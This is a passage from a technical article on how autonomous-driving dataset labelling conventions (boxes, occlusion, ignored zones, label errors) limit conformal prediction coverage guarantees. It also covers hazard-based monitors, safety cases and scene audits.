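| Carried object | In the carrier's box, or in only one person's box if several carry it (*TUMTraf V2X Cooperative Perception Dataset*) | Nothing, if the set covers that person's box |
| Carried bag | Outside the box (*MOT16*) | The bag |
| Hidden parts, camera boxes | Outside the box (Waymo) | The legs of a pedestrian behind a parked car |
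| Hidden parts | Inside the box, at their estimated extent (*The EuroCity Persons Dataset*) | Any part the annotator underestimates |
| Object at least 80% hidden | No box (*Surround-view Fisheye BEV-Perception for Valet Parking*) | The whole object |
| Object with no lidar or radar points | No box (nuScenes, according to Fong and colleagues) | The whole object |
| E-scooter in lidar data | No box (*R-LiViT*) | The scooter |
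| "No Label Zone" | No boxes (Waymo) | Everything in the zone |

KITTI's boxes enclose an object's outermost parts, and EuroCity Persons uses the same convention so that the two datasets are comparable. This convention errs on the safe side, because the box around a pedestrian with an outstretched arm also contains the empty space below the arm.

### Mirrors, doors and trailers

A car's side mirror sticks out roughly 20 centimetres beyond the labelled box. If the ego vehicle passes a parked car with 15 centimetres between its own side and the box, it hits the mirror even though the label is correct and covered. The planner can easily account for this with a fixed allowance, because mirrors vary little in size.

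Car doors are harder to label because they move. According to Fong and colleagues, the nuScenes team treated an object's size and class as constant throughout a scene when checking the annotations. If a parked car's door opens halfway through the scene, a box of constant size either includes about a metre of empty space while the door is shut or leaves the door out once it is open. By contrast, pedestrian boxes in *MOT16* widen and narrow with each stride.

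The nuScenes annotators also saved time by interpolating boxes between frames. Suppose they draw a car's box at two moments one second apart and the software fills in the frame halfway between. If the car is ahead of the ego vehicle and accelerating away at 3 metres per second squared, linear interpolation puts the box 0.375 metres too far away. The team checked the position of every box, but an error of this size is easy to overlook.

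Trailers have their own class in nuScenes, so the problem in the hidden-trailer example should not arise there. The drawbar between a truck and its trailer may still lie outside both boxes. Articulated buses usually get several boxes, which may overlap. *Panoptic nuScenes* (2021), an extension that labels individual lidar points, marks the points in such overlaps as "noise". Fong and colleagues report that these make up less than 0.8% of the points in any class, but on a bus they can fall at the flexible joint, which a vehicle can hit just as it can hit the rest of the bus.

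Datasets also label cyclists differently. Ma and colleagues note that a bicycle's box in nuScenes includes the rider, whereas *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* gives the rider and the bicycle separate boxes. *R-LiViT* uses two boxes in its camera images and one in its lidar data. If a bicycle is 1.1 metres tall and its rider's head is at 1.8 metres, the top edges of the two kinds of bicycle box differ by 35 pixels at a distance of 20 metres, for a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A detector trained under one rule and calibrated under the other would get a wide margin because the labels differ, even if its boxes were correct under the rule it learned. Seen from above, however, the two boxes are almost the same, so the difference would have little effect on a planner that uses only the footprint.

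### Hidden parts

Waymo's camera boxes cover only the visible parts of an object, which can distort distances inferred from them. Suppose a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall is standing 20 metres away, and a parked car hides the lowest 0.8 metres of their body. With the same camera, the whole body would be 85 pixels tall, but the visible part is only 45. Calculating the distance as if the box showed the whole body gives 38 metres. Using the bottom edge of the box instead gives 43 metres, because that edge is 35 pixels below the horizon for a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road.

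In this example, the predicted box may match the label exactly, so the score is zero even though the distance is almost twice the true one. A margin calibrated on visible parts cannot correct this error, because it measures how well the detector finds the visible edge.

EuroCity Persons avoids the problem by asking annotators to estimate the full extent of each person and record how much of it is hidden. The valet-parking annotators also estimate the full extent of partly hidden objects. The labels therefore depend on the annotators' guesses about the hidden parts, and a detector that learns to reproduce those guesses can score well even when they are wrong.

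The valet-parking dataset keeps boxes only for objects that are less than 80% hidden, so a child whose head alone is visible above a car's bonnet may have no label. Leaving out such a box is understandable, because the annotator would have to guess most of it. But children in a car park are likely to step out from behind cars at close range, and coverage doesn't measure how often the detector sees them before they step out.

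### Objects with few sensor returns

Fong and colleagues explain that nuScenes discards boxes without lidar or radar points because the objects in them are probably hidden or distant. Small objects are more likely to lose their boxes this way. *nuScenes* (2019) shows that boxes around pedestrians and bicycles contain fewer lidar points than boxes around cars, which have larger and more reflective surfaces.

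The dataset's lidar has 32 beams spread over about 41 degrees. If the beams are evenly spaced, neighbouring ones are 1.2 metres apart at 50 metres, so a child 1.1 metres tall can stand between two of them. Unless radar detects her, she has no box in that frame, even if the camera image shows her clearly. A vehicle that brakes at 6 metres per second squared can stop within 50 metres from speeds up to about 88 kilometres per hour, so the missing box matters mainly on fast roads.

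Software can apply the same filter when the dataset does not. MMDetection3D, an open-source toolbox for training detectors, generally treats only nuScenes boxes with at least one lidar or radar point as valid, according to its documentation. Developers who calibrate with such a toolbox may remove objects from the calibration set without deciding to.

TUMTraf's annotators follow the opposite rule and label any object they can see in the images, even if it has no lidar points. This makes the labels less dependent on lidar, so an object that lidar did not register can count as a miss for a lidar detector. Fong and colleagues point out that nuScenes includes objects that lidar or radar detects but the cameras cannot see, which unfairly penalizes camera-only detectors. Although this is a flaw in a benchmark, such labels are useful for safety calibration because the vehicle can hit those objects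 too.

The worst case is when the detector and the labels rely on the same sensor. If a car's black paint reflects too little laser light, the detector misses the car, the annotator sees nothing to box, and the calibration data show no error.

### Ignored areas and unused classes

A No Label Zone in Waymo's dataset is an area that the annotators skipped, such as the opposite side of a highway. Developers must flag predictions that overlap a zone for the evaluation software. The zones are fixed polygons on the ground, so an oncoming car that drifts across the median can lack a label until it leaves the zone. If that car and the recording vehicle are each travelling at 30 metres per second, the gap between them shrinks by 60 metres for every second the car remains unlabelled. Skipping the far carriageway saves a lot of annotation work, but the coverage figure cannot be assumed to hold for wrong-way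 traffic.

Benchmarks can also discard labels that annotators have already drawn. In nuScenes, annotators boxed pushchairs, wheelchairs and personal mobility devices such as small scooters, but the class mapping in *nuScenes* (2020) assigns all three to "void" for the detection and tracking challenges. A developer who calibrates on the challenge classes gets no scores for them. This is one of the easier omissions to repair, because the boxes exist and the developer can pool any class that is too rare for its own threshold.

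### Wrong labels

Annotators can also break the labeling rules by mistake. It is hard to establish how often this happens in driving data because dataset publishers rarely discuss quality assurance. Fong and colleagues write that Scale AI, which annotated nuScenes, used several rounds of checks that remain undocumented. The nuScenes team then ran its own checks and found several missing annotations, partly by turning each scene into a video with the boxes drawn in.

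EuroCity Persons required annotators to keep missed people and boxes containing no person each within 1% of the annotated number, and to place the sides of each box to within two pixels. These limits are requirements, not measured error rates. Even two pixels can matter at long range. For a 1.7-metre pedestrian seen from 50 metres with the camera described above, errors of up to two pixels in the top and bottom edges can put the distance inferred from the box's height anywhere between 45 and 57 metres.

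If the conformal set contains the recorded label with probability at least 1 − α, and the recorded label is wrong with probability at most ε, then

P(correct label ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α − ε

The prediction set contains the correct label whenever it contains the recorded label and that label is correct. If the set misses the recorded label at most 5% of the time (α) and 1% of recorded labels are wrong (ε), it contains the correct label at least 94% of the time. This bound holds only if every object has a recorded label, so it does not account for pedestrians whom the labelers overlooked.

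Coverage is often better than this bound because many labeling mistakes raise the threshold. Suppose that, for every threshold, the scores of recorded labels exceed it at least as often as the scores of correct labels do. Calibration keeps the scores of recorded labels within the chosen threshold at a rate of at least 1 − α, so correct labels are also covered at a rate of at least 1 − α, with no deduction for ε.

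Random class errors usually make prediction sets larger than they need to be. Suppose annotators give 200 of 10,000 objects an arbitrary wrong class, and the detector assigns each of these classes a very low probability. At α = 5%, calibration permits about 500 misses. The wrong labels account for 200 of them, which leaves 300 among the 9,800 correctly labeled objects, so coverage of those objects is about 97%, above the 95% target. At α = 1%, calibration permits only about 100 misses, so the sets have to include the wrong class for at least half of the mislabeled objects. Label quality therefore limits how far a developer can usefully lower α.

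Labeled boxes that contain no object have a similar effect. Ma and colleagues re-annotated part of PandaSet because many of its boxes matched no object in the camera images. If a developer gives every missed label an infinite score, enough of these boxes make the margin infinite, even for a detector that correctly ignores them. The vehicle cannot drive with an infinite margin, which is a serious problem but an easy one to notice.

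Label errors are more dangerous when they coincide with the detector's errors. This can happen when annotators save time by correcting the detector's boxes instead of drawing their own. Suppose the predicted boxes for 40 of 1,000 trucks stop half a metre short of the tailgate, and the annotators leave them unchanged. Those trucks get almost perfect scores. If the detector makes the same error equally often on the road, only about 91% of tailgates may be covered at α = 5%, the worst case in the formula.

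A dataset with a low overall label error rate can also have a high error rate in a rare class. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 cars and 100 motorcycles, and annotators label the 20 hardest motorcycles as cars. Only 0.2% of the labels are wrong, but class-conditional calibration for motorcycles uses only the 80 easiest ones. At α = 5%, the threshold is the 77th smallest of their scores. If all 20 mislabelled motorcycles score above it, the prediction sets include "motorcycle" for only 77 of the 100.

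Automated annotation could make such shared errors more common. Ma and colleagues built a system that labels lidar scans using publicly available AI models and the nuScenes guidelines. Its average precision, out of 100, was 63.3 for adults, 5.4 for children and 0.1 for debris. The system may have labelled some of the children as adults. Still, a dataset made this way would omit much of the debris, and a detector built on the same AI models would probably miss many of the same pieces. A developer can check for this by having people label a random sample without seeing any predicted boxes.

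### Contested labels

For some objects, annotators disagree and further checking won't settle it. Datasets usually record the majority's choice. Suppose annotators are unanimous about 80% of objects, and for each of the other 20%, six out of ten choose "cyclist" and four choose "pedestrian". A system that lists only the majority class covers every recorded label, but it covers a randomly chosen annotator's label 92% of the time (80% plus six tenths of 20%).

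Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, show that this gap can be large. They studied skin condition classification, where dermatologists often disagree. When the researchers calibrated on voted labels for 72% coverage, coverage of the experts' annotations fell short by 10% on average.

Their alternative, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, calibrates on the spread of opinion:

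1. For each calibration example, turn the annotations into a probability for each class, such as 0.6 for "cyclist" and 0.4 for "pedestrian".
2. Draw m labels at random from these probabilities.
3. Calculate the nonconformity score of every drawn label and set the threshold from all the scores together.

In the cyclist example at α = 5%, this method requires at least 95% coverage, so 92% is too low. The sets must include "pedestrian" for at least three eighths of the contested objects.

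With one drawn label per example, the method is ordinary split conformal prediction, and the guarantee is 1 − α. But the threshold depends heavily on which labels are drawn. Drawing several labels per example makes the threshold more stable, but it weakens the guarantee because repeated copies of one image are not exchangeable with a new image.

To derive this weaker guarantee, Stutz and colleagues calculate a p-value for each candidate label y and each round of drawing j:

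ρⱼ(y) = (1 + number of calibration scores in round j that are at least s(X, y)) / (n + 1)

A small p-value means y fits worse than almost all the calibration labels. The correct label here is one drawn from the annotators' opinions about the new object. In any single round, its p-value is α or less with probability at most α. The method averages each y's p-values over the m rounds and keeps every y whose average exceeds α.

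Averaging p-values can double the error rate. Suppose one p-value, u, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a second equals 2α − u when u is below 2α and equals u otherwise. The second is also uniform, but the average of the two is exactly α whenever u is below 2α, which happens with probability 2α. Because the p-values in different rounds share the same calibration images, dependence between them is hard to rule out, and the general coverage guarantee is 1 − 2α.

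Stutz and colleagues found coverage close to 1 − α anyway in their experiments. They also give a version that uses part of the calibration set to estimate how the averages are distributed. This version guarantees coverage of (1 − α)(1 − δ), where δ is a small probability that the estimate is too far off, but leaves less data for the main calibration.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction*, restore the full **1 − α** without that extra split. An e-value is a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1. By Markov's inequality, it reaches 1/α with probability at most α. Their example compares the new score with the average of all n + 1 scores, including the new one:

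E = s(X, y) / ((s₁ + … + sₙ + s(X, y)) / (n + 1))

The conformal set contains every y with E below 1/α. E-values each have an expected value of at most 1, so their average does too, regardless of how they depend on each other. Averaging them therefore does not double the error rate.

This guarantee can require much larger prediction sets. With 99 calibration scores and α = 5%, the condition E < 20 allows any score up to about 25 times the calibration average. If the scores are distance errors that average 0.2 metres and follow an exponential distribution, this e-value gives a margin of about 5 metres, compared with 0.6 metres for the usual rank-based threshold. A developer could instead run the p-value version at α/2, which also guarantees 1 − α and needs a margin of roughly 0.7 metres for the same distribution. Other scores or e-values may narrow the difference, but for a vehicle the p-value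 version at α/2 looks more practical here.

Both methods still average over all objects. If only 10% of objects in the cyclist example were contested, sets that never include "pedestrian" for a contested object would cover 96% of the annotators' labels and meet a 95% target. Class-conditional calibration on drawn labels would expose this omission.

The guarantees also cover only what annotators would report. Stutz and colleagues explain that nobody observes labels from the true distribution, so their method can at most guarantee coverage of the experts' combined opinion. If all ten annotators follow an instruction to leave out mirrors, there is no disagreement about mirrors to sample.

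### Vehicle recalls

Recalls show how such gaps in a description can matter on the road, although none of the incidents tested conformal prediction. In 2023, Cruise's system mispredicted the movement of an articulated bus. If the bus's two sections had been labeled with separate boxes, as in nuScenes, both boxes could have been correct in every frame without recording how the sections move together.

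On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo vehicle hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix. Waymo recalled the software on 672 vehicles. It attributed the collision to the low "damage score" the software had given the pole and to a map that did not show a hard road edge in the alley. The system had therefore registered the pole but underestimated the harm of hitting it.

The public Waymo dataset would not expose that error. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), which introduced the dataset, describes its three-dimensional labels as upright boxes with a position, a size and a heading. The dataset has these boxes for vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs, but not for poles. "Pole" is one of the 23 classes for individual lidar points, so a prediction set could cover that label without indicating how much damage the pole would do. Waymo's internal labels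 may be more detailed.

None of the 23 classes is for chains, gates or standing water, all of which figured in Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026. Lidar points on a chain might be labeled "Undefined". A flooded stretch of road would probably be labeled "Road", and any prediction set that included "Road" would cover it.

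## Scores and labels derived from the hazard

Developers can close some of these gaps by adding classes or redrawing boxes. They can also start with a crash they want to prevent and identify the perception errors that would cause it.

### From a crash to a frame-level metric

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) provides a template for the part that links a vehicle's crash rate to the error rate of its perception component. The template is built from hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern pairs a driving scenario, in which some behaviour of the ego vehicle would lead to a crash, with the sequences of perception errors that would cause that behaviour.

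In their left-turn example, the ego vehicle is waiting at an intersection. The crash is a collision with an oncoming car that cannot stop in time, and the hazardous behaviour is starting to turn while that car is too close. The ego vehicle might do this if its detector missed the car, or misjudged its position or speed, over several frames. From this, developers can define an error to count in single frames, such as missing a vehicle within 20 metres. A missed car 50 metres away would not count. The metric is the share of test frames from this scenario that contain the error.

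Salay and colleagues only sketch this example, but invented numbers show how small errors can combine. Suppose the turn takes 5 seconds, and the oncoming car is 60 metres away and travelling at 15 metres per second, so it will arrive in 4 seconds. The system estimates the car's speed from two positions half a second apart. If the first estimate is 1 metre too near and the second 1 metre too far away, the car seems to have moved 5.5 metres instead of 7.5. The system then estimates a speed of 11 metres per second and an arrival time of 5.5 seconds, so the ego vehicle turns, even though a margin of 1 metre would have covered the label both times.

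The template bounds the crash rate for each pattern by a product:

P(crash) = P(scenario) × P(error sequence | scenario) × P(crash | scenario and error sequence)

Adding up the rates for each pattern, plus an allowance for unlisted scenarios, gives an upper bound on the rate of all crashes caused by misperception. To estimate the allowance, Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a US list of pre-crash scenarios that accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. Human drivers caused those crashes, though, and automated vehicles may crash in other ways.

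The researchers calculate how many missed frames a crash requires in a simpler pattern, in which the ego vehicle approaches a stopped car at up to 40 kilometres per hour and the PointPillars detector keeps missing it. The detector processes ten frames per second, and the tracking software drops a car only after nine consecutive misses. They conclude from a physical analysis and simulation that braking must stop for at least 0.48 seconds, or five frames, to cause a crash. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames in an approach of at most 55.

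| | Uncrowded scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames (KITTI) | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which the detector missed the car ahead | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on this rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Bound on 14 or more misses per approach | 0.001% | 0.2% |

The bound, weighted by how common crowded scenes are, is about one crash in 10,000 approaches. The study assumes that a car approaches a stopped car at every intersection and that intersections are 500 metres apart, so the bound is equivalent to about one crash per 5,000 kilometres. It is pessimistic because it counts every sequence with 14 misses as a crash. Crowded scenes contribute almost 90% of the bound, even though the detector missed a smaller share of cars in them, because their estimate comes from only 67 frames and so has a high upper limit. Collecting more crowded scenes might lower the bound more than improving the detector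 would.

The calculation treats misses in different frames as independent, so it could be far too optimistic. Salay and colleagues point out that a detector that misses an unusual car once is likely to keep missing it. If the detector misses one in every 1,000 stopped cars throughout the approach, the crash rate is at least one in 1,000 approaches, ten times the calculated bound.

### Turning a pattern into a score or a label

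A conformal score can avoid the independence assumption by treating each approach as one example. Suppose a developer records the detector's confidence in the stopped car for every frame of an approach and finds the 14th lowest value. If the system keeps all boxes with at least that confidence, it misses the car in at most 13 frames. The score is 1 minus this value, or infinite if 14 or more frames have no matching box. With a calibrated threshold q, the system keeps every box with confidence of at least 1 − q. The probability of 14 or more misses on a new approach is then at most α, however the misses depend on each other.

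The drawback is that matching the bound of one in 10,000 would take at least 9,999 recorded approaches, whereas Salay and colleagues used 1,546 frames.

The pattern can also define a label. While the ego vehicle waits to turn left, each moment could be labeled "unsafe" if an oncoming vehicle reaches the intersection within the next 5 seconds and "safe" otherwise. The conformal set contains one label, both or neither, and the vehicle turns only if the set omits "unsafe". Annotators don't have to draw boxes, because the rest of the recording shows when the oncoming vehicle arrived.

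A middle option is to keep a distance as the score but train it to account for the hazard. In *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025) train a small network to choose a robot's clearance from obstacles at each point on its path, using features such as the width of the passage. Training penalizes a clearance that is too small four times as heavily as one that is too large, and calibration then adds a fixed offset. Over 1,250 trials per method, the robot succeeded 91.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for a standard conformal margin. Its paths were 4.5% longer than those planned without any margin, compared with 12.2% longer for the standard margin. The robot also spent more of its path within 20 centimetres of an obstacle (2.9% compared with 1.8%), which the researchers attribute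 to passing closer where there was plenty of room. The method does not guarantee the 91.5% success rate, because the calibration covers clearance at single points, not collisions over a whole run.

### Warnings that catch most unsafe situations

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, introduced the idea of calibrating a warning system on unsafe situations alone. A developer chooses a measure of safety, such as the distance to the nearest car over the next few seconds, and calls a situation unsafe if the true value falls below a limit. The system has to decide from a predicted value, which may be wrong. The guarantee is

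P(warning | situation is unsafe) ≥ 1 − α

A warning system can be calibrated for class-conditional coverage of the label "unsafe". Suppose "unsafe" means that another car comes within 2 metres, and the calibration set contains 39 such situations. At α = 5%, the threshold is the 38th smallest of the distances the system predicted for them. If that distance is 6 metres, the system warns whenever it predicts 6 metres or less.

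If 1% of all situations are unsafe, the guarantee limits unsafe situations without a warning to 5% of that 1%, or 0.05% of all situations.

Luo and colleagues find that about 30 unsafe examples are enough for a useful system at α = 5%. The usual statistical method would need about 600 to show with 95% confidence that a fixed system misses fewer than 5% of unsafe cases. The conformal method needs fewer partly because its guarantee is weaker, holding only on average over possible calibration sets. The guarantee also allows failures to be correlated. The researchers argue that this matters little to an individual driver, who rarely faces more than one collision, but it may matter to a company with a large fleet.

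The method was tested on driving data from nuScenes and Lyft, with an existing model predicting other road users' movements. An example was labelled unsafe if another road user came within a chosen distance, weighted by direction, which happens far more often than a collision. With 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration, the miss rate stayed within the bound, and on nuScenes the false alarm rate was well below 1%.

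A second test used a robot gripper. At α = 5%, the system missed 5% of failed grasps and gave false alarms for 11% of successful ones. When the researchers replaced the predicted chance of success with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the bound, but the system gave false alarms for 90% to 95% of successful grasps.

### A driving monitor based on vision-language models

*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* applies the same guarantee to a vehicle's planned path. The monitor draws the path on the front camera image and gives the image to a vision-language model, a network that can answer questions about pictures. A simple classifier estimates the probability of a collision from the model's internal state. The monitor raises an alarm if the conformal set includes "unsafe".

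The monitor has separate thresholds for "safe" and "unsafe", and it adjusts each to the scene by giving more weight to calibration images that the model represents similarly to the current one. A correction calculated on separate data restores the guarantee, which still holds only on average over unsafe situations, not for each kind of scene.

The researchers collected 40,455 frames in the CARLA driving simulator, from 30 scenarios involving hard braking, pedestrians on the road or a wall. They set α to 10% and tested two models, Qwen and Cosmos, on scenarios not in the calibration data.

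| Version | Unsafe frames flagged (Qwen, Cosmos) | Safe frames flagged (Qwen, Cosmos) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | 4.6%, 39.1% | 0.3%, 1.9% |
| Adjusted to the scene, one final correction for both labels | 70.9%, 66.7% | 15.4%, 11.9% |
| Separate thresholds, not adjusted to the scene | 77.5%, 80.5% | 27.7%, 30.4% |
| Separate thresholds, adjusted to the scene | 89.6%, 88.4% | 51.8%, 44.5% |

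Calibration clearly helps, since Qwen's own answers flagged fewer than one unsafe frame in 20. But the separate thresholds without scene adjustment fell well short of the 90% of unsafe frames they should have flagged if the calibration and test frames were exchangeable. Adjusting to the scene brought the rate close to 90%, but also raised the share of safe frames flagged by 14 to 24 percentage points. Raising the unadjusted threshold would also have caught more unsafe frames, so measuring the adjustment's contribution would require a comparison at equal coverage. The researchers also report that the results are sensitive to the adjustment's settings.

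Flagging half of all safe frames would make a vehicle almost unusable. With Qwen, the test produced about three false alarms for each correct one on data where 16% of frames were unsafe. If only one frame in 1,000 were unsafe, the same detection and false-positive rates would give almost 580 false alarms for each correct one.

### Predicting the chance of staying safe

A monitor can also output a probability of safety, which lets the vehicle slow down slightly at 95% and stop at 50%. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) use recent camera images to predict whether a system will be safe a given number of frames later. They test this on a simulated racing car, a simulated pole balanced on a cart, and a small physical car that must stay in its lane.

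One method first adjusts the predicted probabilities of safety to match observed frequencies. It then sorts the predictions into bins and draws many random samples from each bin. The score for each sample is the difference between the average predicted probability of safety and the share of cases that were actually safe. The usual rank formula turns these scores into an error bound for each bin. With a 95% target, the bounds held 96% to 99% of the time and averaged 4 to 9 percentage points.

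These bounds apply to averages over a bin, not to single images. Suppose a bin's average predicted safety is 90%, and that average is exactly right. Four fifths of its images could show situations that are certain to stay safe, while the rest have a 50% chance of a violation. A vehicle in one of the dangerous situations would still receive a predicted safety of about 90%.

Predictions also get less accurate further ahead. For the racing car, one of the best models wrongly predicted safety in 18% of unsafe cases at 60 frames ahead and in 36% at 180 frames. Some models predict future images and then classify them as safe or unsafe, and the predicted images can look different from real ones. On racing-car images with a strong shift of this kind, the standard classifier labelled 53% of the unsafe ones safe, compared with 0.4% for normal images. Adapting the classifier to each new image, without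 extra labels, reduced this to 7%.

### Error bounds that depend on the vehicle's state

If engineers know how the vehicle moves and how its controller responds, they can calibrate limits on perception errors and calculate the consequences. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) does this with reachability analysis, which computes every state the system could reach given those limits.

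Geng and colleagues divide the possible states into regions, such as a straight corridor and the area near a corner, and calibrate a separate error limit for each, because a single limit for the whole run would be too wide in most places. A calibration run's score for a region is its largest perception error there. The miscoverage levels of the regions add up to α, so with probability at least 1 − α, every error in a new run is within the limit for its region. Then the vehicle stays inside the computed set of states. If none of those states is a collision, the probability of a collision during the run is at most α.

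They compared this method with one that sets a separate limit for each time step, which has to be wide whenever some of the runs are passing a difficult spot. The target coverage was 95% for both. In Mountain Car, where a simulated car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, using seven regions reduced the total width of the reachable sets from 5.5 to 4.4 but increased verification time from 48 to 256 hours. For a one-tenth-scale racing car taking a corner, the total area was nearly the same, the guaranteed distance from the walls rose from 20 to 21 centimetres, and coverage on test runs rose from 94.7% to 97.5%.

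Much of the computing time goes into following separate branches, because a small error can change the controller's decision. Merging similar branches saves time but makes the result more conservative. With at most 25 branches instead of 300, verifying the racing car took 49 hours instead of 213, but the guaranteed distance from the walls fell to 9 centimetres.

This guarantee is about the hazard itself, but it depends on an accurate model of the vehicle and its surroundings. On a public road, those surroundings include other drivers and pedestrians, whose behaviour no known equation describes. The guarantee also applies only to the controller used to collect the calibration runs.

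### Problems with hazard labels

Like "occupied", "unsafe" needs a definition. In the vision-language study, a path is unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds leads to a collision. A vehicle travelling at 30 metres per second covers 75 metres in that time, the same distance it needs to stop when braking at 6 metres per second squared. At higher speeds, a path towards a stationary obstacle can count as safe when it is already too late to stop. If a wet road reduces braking to 4 metres per second squared, this can happen above 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres per hour. A longer horizon would help, but it would make the outcome harder to predict, as the racing-car results show.

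The label also depends on the controller, because the 2.5-second test assumes that the vehicle follows the path with one particular controller and never replans. If the path ends just behind a stopped car, a controller that brakes late hits the car while a better one stops in time, so the same image and path would get different labels. Changing the controller can therefore make the old calibration labels wrong, even if the camera and the road are unchanged.

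Real examples of serious hazards are scarce. Waymo's 2025 recall report includes 16 barrier collisions, but a finite threshold at α = 5% requires at least 19 examples, so a monitor calibrated on those collisions alone would have to warn all the time. Developers can use near misses instead, as Luo and colleagues effectively did, but the errors that precede a near miss may differ from those that precede a crash.

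*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates a failure detector for robots on successful runs alone, which avoids the shortage of failure examples. The resulting guarantee limits false alarms but does not limit how many failures the detector misses.

Simulators can supply any number of collisions, and Mao and colleagues used them partly because real recordings rarely contain enough safety violations. But simulated labels may not transfer to real streets. Simulated pedestrians follow programmed rules about when to step back, and if real pedestrians hesitate more, the same path past the same kerb may have a different outcome. The vision-language monitor had trouble even with new scenarios in the same simulator, so its coverage could drop more on real streets. Hand-labelling is an alternative when the hazard is simple to define. Mao and colleagues labelled more than 10,000 images for the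 small physical car in 5 to 10 hours, but they only had to judge whether the car was in its lane.

Warnings can also corrupt the data that developers collect later. Suppose a system warns drivers in 95 of 100 unsafe situations, and all 95 avoid the danger. The log then contains only the five unsafe outcomes that had no warning, so the miss rate appears to be 100% instead of 5%. Luo and colleagues define "unsafe" by what would happen without a warning, and they leave the effect of warnings on outcomes to future work.

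### Reasons to keep object-level coverage

Many planners can use the same calibrated distance to an object's near edge. If one planner keeps 1 metre from parked cars and its successor keeps 1.5 metres, the distance works for both, but a label based on the first rule is wrong for the second. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) makes this argument for monitors in general. Its monitor predicts reusable quantities, such as distances and speeds, and conformal prediction turns them into guaranteed lower bounds on safety for whichever rule applies. This reuse can make the bounds looser, depending on whether calibration comes before or after the monitor combines its predictions over time.

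The new planner may still take the vehicle into different scenes, so object-level calibration depends on it to some extent, but the labels stay correct. They are also plentiful, because every ordinary drive supplies thousands of boxes and very few collisions.

Object-level coverage also makes faults easier to trace. If a vehicle hits a parked van after a hazard monitor gave no warning, the developer knows only that the monitor failed. If the system also has calibrated boxes, the developer can check whether the conformal set contained the van's label. A missed label indicates an error in detection or calibration. If the set contained the label, the cause is more likely to be the planner, the predicted motion or something the label left out, such as an open door.

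This separation suits the template by Salay and colleagues, in which replacing a detector changes only the frame-level error rates and the values calculated from them. A hazard monitor is harder to fit into such an argument. According to *CUBICS* (2026), runtime monitors typically report whether the system has violated a constraint, and usually lack a way to pass this evidence through a modular safety case.

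Some evidence suggests that a model of the system also improves accuracy. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026), monitors that learned how a system moves between states were far more accurate than conformal monitors that estimated the risk directly with a neural network. Mao and colleagues also found that models that predicted the future and then judged its safety generally performed better over long horizons than models that predicted safety in one step. Both results favour keeping intermediate steps, though neither concerns object boxes.

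### Auditing hazards despite coverage

A developer who keeps object-level coverage still has to find out how often hazards occur although the conformal set covered the label. Calibration cannot provide this number, but an audit can:

1. Draw scenes at random from the roads and conditions where the vehicle will drive, taking at most one from each drive.
2. Keep the scenes in which the conformal set contains all the labels.
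3. Replay each of them with the vehicle's actual planner and controller.
4. Count the scenes in which a hazard arises, using evidence other than the labels.
5. Calculate an upper bound on the hazard rate.

If the true rate among covered scenes is p, the chance of finding no hazards in n independent scenes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n**

With no hazards in 3,000 covered scenes, the bound is about 0.1%. It rises to 0.16% with one hazard, 0.26% with three and 0.57% with ten. If α = 5% and the audit finds no hazards, the total hazard rate is at most 5.1%, with 95% confidence in the audited part.

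The evidence in step 4 matters most. In the hidden-trailer example, about 1% of covered scenes end in a collision, so 3,000 covered scenes should contain about 32. But if the replay software reconstructs each scene from its labelled boxes, the trailers disappear and the audit finds none of these collisions. The replay has to use the raw laser points or a second set of labels drawn under a different rule, such as "mark everything the vehicle must not touch".

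The scenes also have to be independent. If a developer takes 30 frames from each of 100 drives, a hazard such as a badly mounted sensor may affect all 30 frames of a drive or none. In the worst case, the audit contains only 100 independent examples, so finding no hazards gives a bound of 3%.

Once the planner leaves the recorded path, replay has no camera or lidar data from the new position, and the recorded road users do not react to the vehicle. Simulation can fill these gaps, but it relies on its own assumptions. Salay and colleagues suggest simulating scenarios with randomly injected perception errors and counting the crashes. A developer could test covered errors the same way, by giving the planner a predicted box whose conformal set only just contains the true label.

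To obtain 3,000 covered scenes at 95% coverage, the developer has to draw about 3,160, and replaying the other 160 takes little extra work. If 16 of those 160 lead to a hazard and none of the covered scenes do, the upper bound on the total hazard rate is about 0.8%, much lower than 5.1%. The coverage guarantee is still useful because the 0.8% applies only to the planner used in the replay and doesn't identify which component to fix. If the planner changes, the developer has to repeat the replay, but the 5% limit on missed labels remains valid as long as the vehicle still meets similar scenes.

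A bound of 0.1% per scene is also weak for a vehicle that drives every day. At 1,000 separate scenes a day, the bound would allow one hazard a day. Showing that hazards occur in fewer than one scene in a million would take about 3 million covered scenes without a hazard.

Targeted sampling can reduce this number for known dangers. A trailer that appears in 1% of scenes turns up only about 30 times in 3,000 random scenes. If none of those 30 scenes contains a hazard, the upper limit on the hazard rate among trailer scenes is just under 10%. If the developer instead replays 300 covered trailer scenes and finds no hazards, the limit is 1%. Multiplying this limit by the frequency of trailers, as in the safety case template, shows that they contribute at most 0.01% to the overall hazard rate. This method works only for dangers that someone has thought to list.

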